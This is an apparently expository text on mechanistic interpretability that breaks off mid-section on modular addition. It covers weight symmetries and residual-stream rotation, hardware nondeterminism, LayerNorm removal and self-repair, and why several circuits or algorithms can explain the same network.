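Reordering neurons leaves the network's output unchanged because the next layer sums their contributions, and the order of terms doesn't affect a sum. Rescaling a neuron can also leave the output unchanged because ReLU(*cz*) = *c*·ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*. For example, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change.

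The claim "Neuron 2 detects when *x*₂ is above 1" is false of the reordered network. "The neuron that compares the two inputs is the more active one" remains true after reordering but not after rescaling. Setting the other neuron to zero lowers the output by 3 in every version. Ranking ReLU neurons by how active they are may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of scale, while ranking them by the effect of ablation does not depend on scale.

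A layer with *h* neurons has *h*! possible orders. For one MLP of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons, that number has more than 9,000 digits. Rescaling these neurons would not preserve the output, because GPT-2 uses a smoothed relative of ReLU that does not scale in the same way.

There may be other rewrites that nobody has listed. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys what mathematicians have proved about this. Under known conditions, two simple tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same neurons, apart from their order and a change of sign. ReLU networks can have rewrites beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 0 outputs zero whether its added constant is 0 or −1. But ReLU networks with a single hidden layer have no such extra rewrites unless two of their neurons switch on at exactly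 the same boundary.

These theorems limit multiple realizability. Within such a family of networks, a network's outputs on every possible input determine its mechanism, apart from the order and scale of its units. Networks that agree only on a test set, however large, can still have different mechanisms. The theorems also cover only networks much simpler than a transformer.

### Changing coordinates inside an attention head

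Engineers can reorder attention heads as freely as neurons. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have about 479 million orders. Each head also has some internal freedom. To decide how much the token at position *i* attends to the token at position *j*, a head multiplies the vector at *i* by a query matrix *W*_Q and the vector at *j* by a key matrix *W*_K, then takes the dot product of the results:

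score = (*x*ᵢ*W*_Q)(*x*ⱼ*W*_K)ᵀ = *x*ᵢ (*W*_Q*W*_Kᵀ) *x*ⱼᵀ

An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. Replacing *W*_Q by *W*_Q*M* and *W*_K by *W*_K(*M*⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix *M*, leaves that product unchanged because *M* and its inverse cancel. The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies and where it writes it, can be changed in the same way. A claim about the fifth entry of a head's query vector therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unlike a claim about the query–key product.

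Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. This can restrict the choice of *M*, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes.

### Rotating the residual stream

The rewrite that matters most for claims about directions changes the coordinates of the whole residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that this change leaves a transformer's outputs identical if the network uses RMS normalization. Before each attention or MLP block, RMS normalization divides the stream vector by its root-mean-square size, so the block always receives a vector of the same length.

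The proof needs an orthogonal matrix *Q*, one for which *QQ*ᵀ = *I*. Multiplying by such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Because normalization only divides by length, it makes no difference whether the rotation comes before or after it:

RMSNorm(*xQ*) = RMSNorm(*x*)*Q*

RMS normalization usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Engineers first move these numbers into the weights that come next, where they have the same effect. Each block then reads the stream through an input matrix *W*_in, does its nonlinear work *σ*, and writes back through an output matrix *W*_out:

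new *x* = *x* + *σ*(RMSNorm(*x*) *W*_in) *W*_out

Now multiply the starting token vectors by *Q*, replace every *W*_in by *Q*ᵀ*W*_in and every *W*_out by *W*_out*Q*, and put *Q*ᵀ in front of the final matrix that produces the logits. The computation goes as follows:

1. The stream starts as *xQ* instead of *x*.
2. Normalization gives RMSNorm(*x*)*Q*.
3. The new input matrix gives RMSNorm(*x*)*QQ*ᵀ*W*_in, which is RMSNorm(*x*)*W*_in. The block receives exactly the numbers it received before, so its attention patterns and neuron activations are the same.
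4. The new output matrix writes the old result multiplied by *Q*, and the stream becomes (new *x*)*Q*.
5. After the last block, *Q*ᵀ undoes the rotation and the logits are unchanged.

Any constants that a block adds to the stream also have to be rotated by *Q*.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates with values *x* = (3, 4), and a neuron reads it with weights (2, 1), which gives 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. One rotation turns *x* into (5, 0) and the neuron's weights into (2, −1), which gives 5×2 + 0×(−1) = 10. The statement "The second coordinate is large on this input" was true before the rotation and is now false, although the neuron's weighted sum is the same.

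GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, an older operation that subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this breaks the symmetry because taking an average singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream. This leaves only RMS normalization, so GPT-2 can be rotated too.

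| Rewrite | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons or heads | Their numbers | What each one does and what it feeds |
| Rescaling ReLU neurons | Sizes of activations and of single weights | When each neuron is active and what it adds to the next layer |
| Changing coordinates inside a head | Single queries, keys and values | Attention patterns; query–key and value–output products |
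| Rotating the residual stream | Single coordinates, stored direction vectors, entries of the query–key and value–output products | Attention patterns, MLP neuron activations, lengths and angles in the stream, the scores that the query–key products give |

The residual stream can be rotated without changing the network's outputs, provided the weights that read from and write to it are adjusted to match, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates separately. MLP neurons can't be rotated this way. Each neuron applies its nonlinear function to a single number, so mixing neurons together changes the result.

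A claim about a direction still holds if the vector is rotated too. Anyone who used *v* to detect or steer something in the original network must use *vQ* in the rewritten one. A sparse autoencoder trained on the original stream will produce nonsense on the rotated one, but rotating its input and output weights by *Q* restores its original features exactly. If the engineers did not publish *Q*, an auditor who has both sets of weights can calculate it, since each token's new starting vector is its old one times *Q*.

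### Why engineers rotate networks

Ashkboos and colleagues rotated models to shrink them. They chose a rotation that lined up the coordinates with the directions in which the residual stream varies most, then deleted the coordinates along which it varies least. The rotation doesn't change the model's outputs, but the deletion does. The method removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its score on a set of standard tasks.

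The main use since then has been quantization. Language models tend to have a few stream coordinates with far larger values than the rest. If one scale covers all of them, the largest value sets the size of the rounding step, and small values round to zero. A suitable rotation spreads the large value across the coordinates. For instance, a rotation matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude turns a value of 100 in one of 4,096 coordinates into about 1.6 in each. *QuaRot* (2024) used this to run models with 4-bit numbers.

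Research on quantization still relies on this rotation. *ConQuR* (2026) describes four rotations in current use, two of which are merged into the stored weights and two of which must be computed as the model runs. *PrismQuant* (2026) uses a single rotation of the residual stream for the whole network, which adds no computation when the model runs. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip for 8-bit models that keeps the residual stream in rotated form.

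An auditor who finds that an old direction no longer works in a quantized model should therefore check for a rotation before concluding that quantization destroyed the feature. The practice also shows a limit of the symmetry argument, since two networks with the same outputs can respond differently to a later change. The original and rotated networks compute the same function, but rounding acts on single coordinates, so it damages one more than the other. Rescaling can have a similar effect on pruning. If an engineer deletes the smallest weights, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 beforehand makes them less likely to be deleted.

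### What computer arithmetic does to an exact identity

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078, because the two small numbers together exceed half that gap. Adding 1 to 0.0016 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

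Different chips add up the terms of a matrix product in different orders, so the same weights can produce different text even when the network hasn't been rewritten. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three language models on three types of Nvidia chip with the same prompts and software. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so there was no deliberate randomness. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31 to 100 per cent of problems received different text on at least two of the chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that results were identical to the last bit when the hardware, software and number format were fixed, so these differences come from the implementation, not chance.

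For most findings, the effect is smaller than these figures suggest. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest logits at each position and how much changing the chip shifted that gap. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, while the median shift was 0.063. Only about 1 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.1. But an answer contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and once one changes, the model continues from a different text. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) avoided this build-up by checking each token given the same preceding text and random seed. In most settings, over 98 per cent of tokens then matched. The remaining noise was small enough that they could reliably tell a 4-bit copy of a model from the original within 300 tokens.

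Greater numerical precision removes most of the differences. Yuan and colleagues ran one 7-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, over 90 per cent of the answers diverged at some point, but only 2.2 per cent did with 32-bit numbers. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of the additions, and only one problem in the experiment still gave different results.

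A claim about the exact text of an answer is thus fragile even when the weights stay the same. A claim about accuracy is more reliable, except on small tests. In BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 settings for Yuan and colleagues' model was about 1 percentage point on the 500 problems, but 9 points on a competition with only 30. Findings that rest on large differences should hold. For example, GPT-2 small's average lead for "Mary" over "John" is more than fifty times the typical shift that Cooper and colleagues measured, though in other models.

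### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Some rewrites preserve a network's outputs only approximately. Interpretability researchers have long wanted to remove LayerNorm because it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so any component that lengthens the stream reduces the effect of all the others. They cannot fold this division into the weights because the divisor depends on the input. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, therefore fine-tuned GPT-2 small to work without LayerNorm, and Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2.

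Baroni and colleagues replaced LayerNorm's changing divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they replaced one at a time and trained the network briefly after each step. They also trained copies with LayerNorm intact for just as long, to separate the effects of removing it from the effects of extra training.

The resulting models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered collection of texts, their average loss (the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. The filter excluded texts with tokens that never occurred in the training data used to remove LayerNorm, such as control characters. On the unfiltered collection, the largest model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss hardly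 differed, so nearly all of the increase must come from a handful of texts on which the new model was wildly overconfident. The two networks are therefore close to equivalent on typical text but not on those texts.

Some mechanisms changed little when LayerNorm was removed. Baroni and colleagues patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small on 480 indirect object prompts, layer by layer and position by position, and found very similar patterns with and without LayerNorm. This supports the claim that information about the names still takes roughly the same route through the network. But the test is too coarse to show whether heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 still copy the names.

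Confidence neurons stopped having an effect when LayerNorm was removed from GPT-2 medium. These neurons are in the last MLP and have large weights, but they push all the logits about equally, so they hardly favour any token. They increase the norm of the residual stream, which makes LayerNorm scale everything else down and leaves the model less sure of its prediction. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) in the original model, the ordinary retrained copy and the version without LayerNorm. Ablating them increased the loss in the original but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm, which was also more confident in general. A researcher who looked only at the weights would have concluded that the mechanism had survived, because the neurons were in the same place with the same distinctive weights.

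In ordinary GPT-2 models, the residual stream vector at the first position grows to several times the length of the others, and many heads attend heavily to it. Without LayerNorm, this vector stayed close to the others in length, but the share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 per cent. The vector's length therefore cannot fully explain why so many heads attend to the first token.

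Removing LayerNorm also made it possible to check a standard method. Researchers usually estimate how much a head adds directly to the right answer by holding the LayerNorm divisor fixed at its value in the normal run. In the original GPT-2 small, these estimates were off by an average of 49 per cent of the true direct effect. Without LayerNorm, the error was zero, as it mathematically must be.

### Self-repair

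LayerNorm also affects the results of ablating a component. Later parts of the network may compensate for the loss, as the backup name-movers do in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They measured a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the fall in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. If a head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3.

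They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair needs no backup component. A head that helps to predict the right token tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. If *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S*′ the divisor after it, the change in the logit is

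Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks so that *S*/*S*′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02×15 − 1.02×0.5, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 per cent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, because it applies to the whole logit.

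Rushing and Nanda showed this most clearly in Pythia-160M, a small model in which the last attention layer and the last MLP run in parallel. Only the final LayerNorm comes after a head in that layer, so any repair must be due to rescaling. On the 2 per cent of tokens where one such head contributed most, ablating it shrank LayerNorm's divisor 91 per cent of the time.

They estimate LayerNorm's contribution at about 30 per cent, averaged over several models rather than for Pythia-160M alone. They calculated this as a share of the head's direct effect, although they also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Because the raw values were too extreme to average, they limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100 per cent. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

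Other repairs involve active components, such as MLP neurons that normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons responsible vary with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens they examined.

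The backup name-movers may not be a separate kind of head either. Rushing and Nanda found that they also copy names in ordinary text, without any ablation. On the indirect object task, they began copying when given the residual stream that the regular name-movers normally read. One explanation is that several heads can copy the name, the earliest one does, and its output suppresses copying in the later ones. If so, "backup" describes a head's position in that order rather than a special function. Previous-token heads seem to have no such substitutes, so the explanation cannot cover every part of the circuit.

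Whether researchers can ignore normalization therefore depends on the claim. They can probably omit it when describing how information about names moves through GPT-2 small, since the route looked much the same after LayerNorm was removed. But they need to account for it when explaining confidence neurons or using ablation to estimate a head's importance. In a model without LayerNorm, the same head could write the same output and still appear more important, because nothing would rescale the residual stream after the head was ablated. Researchers can measure this effect by ablating a head twice, once normally and once with the LayerNorm divisors held at their original values, and comparing the results.

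## When several explanations fit the same network

Two ways of ablating the same head can give different estimates of its importance. Similarly, two researchers can find different circuits or algorithms in the same network, so a difference between the circuits found in a model and in its quantized copy may have nothing to do with quantization. Before asking whether a finding carries over, researchers need to know how many other explanations fit the original network equally well.

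### Counting the explanations of a small network

A language model has too many possible circuits for anyone to check them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and then looked for explanations using the two approaches that researchers use on larger models.

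*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* tested every subset of a network's neurons and connections as a network of its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. It then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output always matched the neuron's activation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

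The researchers first wrote down a formula for XOR, then searched for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tried two formulas, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both passed the usual causal test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. By their count, a network of this depth could fit 56 XOR formulas, so testing more of them might have found more placements.

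As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

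These counts include many near-duplicates, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But the two formulas for XOR are competing explanations, because the network computes "A or B" under one and not under the other.

An even smaller network shows how such rivals arise. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*) + *x*

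where each term comes from its own neuron and the output is always *x*. Suppose researchers test it on inputs between 0 and 1 and remove neurons by setting them to zero. The third neuron alone outputs *x*, and so does the first, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. These two circuits have no neuron in common, and both are perfect. A search that starts with the whole network and removes one neuron at a time finds neither of them. Removing the first or third neuron makes the output 0, and removing the second makes it 2*x*, so the search stops with all three neurons still in place.

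Testing on negative inputs would eliminate one of the two small circuits. At *x* = −1 the network outputs −1, but the first neuron alone outputs 0. Testing a wider range of inputs can therefore rule out some explanations, but more than one may remain.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several ways to respond when more than one explanation fits a network. Researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. They could prefer the simplest one, though it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They could require an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or test it against several criteria at once, as Vilas and colleagues recommend. There may also be no reasonable standard that leaves only one explanation. Similarly, classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations,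 which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

Accepting any explanation that predicts a network's outputs well is reasonable if the network will never change, but risky if it will. In the three-neuron example, both small circuits predict the network's outputs perfectly between 0 and 1. Someone who believed that the third neuron alone produced those outputs would expect pruning the first to be harmless, but it would reduce every output to 0. Requiring the explanation to account for the omitted neurons would have exposed this mistake.

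### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

The causal test that both XOR formulas passed comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task about two pairs of items. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

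- *B*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't.
- *B*₂ is the same for the second pair.
- The answer is yes if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Here is a simplified version of their network, for inputs that are each 0 or 1:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),  *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),  *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄),  *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

*y* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄) + ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

The network outputs "yes" when *y* = 0. Suppose a researcher thinks that *h*₁ and *h*₂ together store *B*₁, and that *h*₃ and *h*₄ together store *B*₂. To test this, the researcher picks a base input and a source input. They copy *B*₂ from the source run of the algorithm into its base run, and do the same with *h*₃ and *h*₄ in the network.

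| Run | *B*₁, *B*₂ | Algorithm's answer | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | No | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | No |
| Source input 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | No | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | No |
| Base input after the swap | 1, 1 | Yes | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |

Neither input gives a yes by itself, but the algorithm predicts that the swap will, and it does. If the researcher had assigned *B*₂ to *h*₄ alone, the test would have failed on the base input 1, 1, 1, 0. The mismatch for that input shows up in *h*₃, so replacing *h*₄ leaves the answer at no when the algorithm predicts yes.

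Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (swaps after which the two answers match) / (swaps tested)

The general definition covers every allowed intervention, not only swaps. Write *L* for the network, *H* for the algorithm, *i* for an intervention on the network and *ω*(*i*) for the matching intervention on the algorithm. If *τ* translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

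*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*))

Translating the result of the changed network must give the same values as running the changed algorithm. This equation supports a claim about the algorithm, but as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, it does not by itself settle where the network represents each variable. To make a claim about location, researchers must also give each variable its own group of neurons, as the example does with *h*₃ and *h*₄.

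Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Researchers therefore apply an invertible function *φ*, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations, swap some of the new coordinates, and then apply the inverse of *φ*. In the usual method, distributed alignment search, *φ* is a rotation trained to maximize IIA. Geiger and colleagues describe a network, trained on the matching task, in which nobody could find the two variables in separate sets of neurons, but a rotation of one layer revealed them.

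### Maps that can find any algorithm

The definition doesn't require *φ* to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if *φ* can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations in each layer, that each layer can lead to any output, that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit inside it, and that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is. Language models seem to meet these conditions at least approximately.

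Each input produces a different pattern of activations, so a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the two inputs behind a swap and set the network's activations to whatever produces the answer the algorithm predicts. The network then agrees with the algorithm on every swap, but only because of the map.

The same team showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. For the task of indirect object identification, they used an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on EleutherAI's Pythia language models, which come in many sizes with copies saved during training. With non-linear maps, the algorithm had perfect IIA in untrained models with random weights. These models had not learned to identify indirect objects, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

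The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map gave it nearly perfect IIA at every stage. IIA with rotations followed the model's performance much more closely. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences contained names missing from the maps' training data.

### Putnam's rock

Philosophers know a similar result. Putnam identified pain with a functional state in 1967, but later argued against that view in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock is in a slightly different physical state at each of four moments. If we call the rock's first and third states "A" and its second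 and fourth states "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence. If that is enough to implement a program, a rock runs whatever program a mind runs.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. Labelling four past moments doesn't determine what the rock would have done otherwise. A real implementation must also go to the right next state from states it didn't happen to visit. On Chalmers's account, the state of a complex computation also has several components, and the physical system must have a separate part for each, with matching causal relations between the parts.

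In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended the weaker claim that over a limited time any such system matches the trace of one run of a program. This is of little use in interpretability, where researchers want to predict runs they have not seen. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, raises a more relevant problem, that a single system might implement several complex automata at once, even by standards like Chalmers's. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network, with its two formulas, is a small example.

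Swapping variables tests what the network would have done in other circumstances, so it meets much of Chalmers's demand. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the theorem about non-linear maps as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, since a sufficiently contrived map can pass causal tests that rule out his rock.

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. There is some justification for this, because a network's next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix and can easily use information that is laid out linearly. But some networks store information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their own preference for linear maps. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map makes the test succeed, but they argue that this does not always explain anything. They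 say a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. This seems the better answer, because researchers can check those predictions, and doing so would rule out the map that failed on new names.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parasite Features* that even a map as simple as an invertible linear one can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network. This roughly requires only one direction that clearly separates the inputs by some property and another that controls the output. They trained maps on Pythia-1B that treated the gender of a subject as if it decided whether the verb was singular or plural. After a swap, "The man next to the counter" could be made to continue with "are", although English has no such rule and nobody expects the model to follow one.

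Their more worrying example is an explanation that researchers might well believe. In 27 + 64, the ones digits add to more than 9, so a 1 carries to the tens, while in 18 + 11 nothing carries. If a model stores whether a 1 carries as a variable, copying that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found two dimensions in which such swaps worked well. But deleting those dimensions reduced the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so its addition hardly seems to depend on them. Later components could have compensated for the loss, as they do after many ablations, so the result is strong evidence but not proof. Researchers who report a high IIA should at least run the same check.

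### Different circuits for the same task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search with different settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, varying choices such as how to ablate a connection and how to score the result, with every option taken from published software. The search returned a circuit for 7,561 combinations of settings, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44 per cent mainly in the late ones.

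The 4 per cent figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit with 10 connections and one with 1,000 can overlap by at most 1 per cent. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about whether the work was mainly in early, middle or late layers, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but a claim about location based on one of them would be unreliable.

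Circuits with different connections may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should continue with D. They used groups of tokens that differed only in how common they were. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections found with one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group gave different circuits. In small transformers that the team had trained to use two separate mechanisms, the same tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as in structure.

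Mahale's circuits, by contrast, agreed in function barely more than they would by chance. This is probably because Mahale varied the search method, the scoring and the size, while Makou and colleagues used one search method throughout. Researchers have to run the circuits to learn whether two of them work the same way, since a list of shared connections would not have been enough in either case.

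Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran each circuit on examples that it was not made for. They took four tasks and wrote variants of each, for instance with three people instead of two, or with passive sentences instead of active ones. In three language models they searched for a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5 per cent of connections. They scored a circuit's faithfulness as

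(*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

where *m* is the lead of the right answer in logits and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. A circuit transferred to another variant if it did about as well there as that variant's own circuit.

| Result for a pair of variants | Pairs | Median overlap in connections |
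|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred both ways, and for indirect object identification only 3 of 21 did. Some failures were large. In a task where the model reads which item is in which box and then names the item in a given box, a circuit for the first box in the list scored 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. The overlap in connections also fell with distance, from 0.60 to 0.76 for circuits of neighbouring positions down to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Across all 136 pairs, however, the median overlap was almost the same whether both circuits transferred or only one did, so overlap alone is a poor way to distinguish those two results. Even the circuits that failed both ways had much in common, since two random selections of 5 per cent of the connections would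 have an overlap of only about 0.03.

One-way transfer need not indicate two separate mechanisms, because one variant may use everything the other does and something more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. A high score doesn't show that there is only one mechanism either. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the box task and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuits found for each task alone scored near or below zero on the other task.

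These differences within one network are the baseline for comparing two networks. Suppose the circuits found in a model and its 4-bit copy have an overlap of 0.5. If two searches of the original model, using different samples of the same kind of sentence, find circuits with an overlap of 0.9, rounding has probably changed something. If those circuits also have an overlap of 0.5, the comparison gives no evidence of a change. The prompts, settings and circuit size should be the same for both networks, because changing any of them can produce a difference by itself. Comparisons of features need a similar baseline, since two SAEs trained on the same activations find partly different features.

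### Defining when two networks share an interpretation

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) builds a baseline of this kind into its test. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets researchers compare two networks without first writing down either one's algorithm. The definition still depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. If they allow every map, almost any network implements almost any algorithm, and the definition no longer distinguishes one interpretation from another.

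One test of whether two networks share an interpretation uses variants of each network, made by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. The test compares a network's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant and the other network should each be closer about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 in that case and 0 if the variant is always closer.

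They first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the six programs sorted the numbers and two counted duplicates. Each program had 100 variants with different weights and architectures. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The score therefore reflected degrees of similarity between algorithms as well as exact matches.

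On the indirect object task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits, but it is weaker evidence than the test with known programs. Pythia models of all sizes have the same training data and nearly the same architecture, so their activations might be similar whatever algorithm they used. The method also requires choosing a circuit first to determine which components lie outside it, and a different choice could change the score.

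## Small networks whose algorithms are fully worked out

Sun and Toneva knew which of their transformers shared an algorithm because people had programmed them by hand. Training doesn't produce a written program, but if the task is simple enough, researchers can sometimes reconstruct the algorithm a network learned, write it as a formula and check it on every possible input. They can then retrain the network from a different random start, or with a slightly different architecture, and see which parts of the formula change.

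### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition, the task researchers have studied most, works like the hours on a clock face. Addition modulo 12 starts again at 0 after 11, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

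By then the network was adding angles. Let *p* be the modulus and *k* a whole number, the frequency, and write *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn each input into a point on a circle, so that *a* becomes (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) and *b* becomes (cos *wb*, sin *wb*).
2. Combine these into the point for *a* + *b*, using cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching rule for the sine.
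3. Give each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

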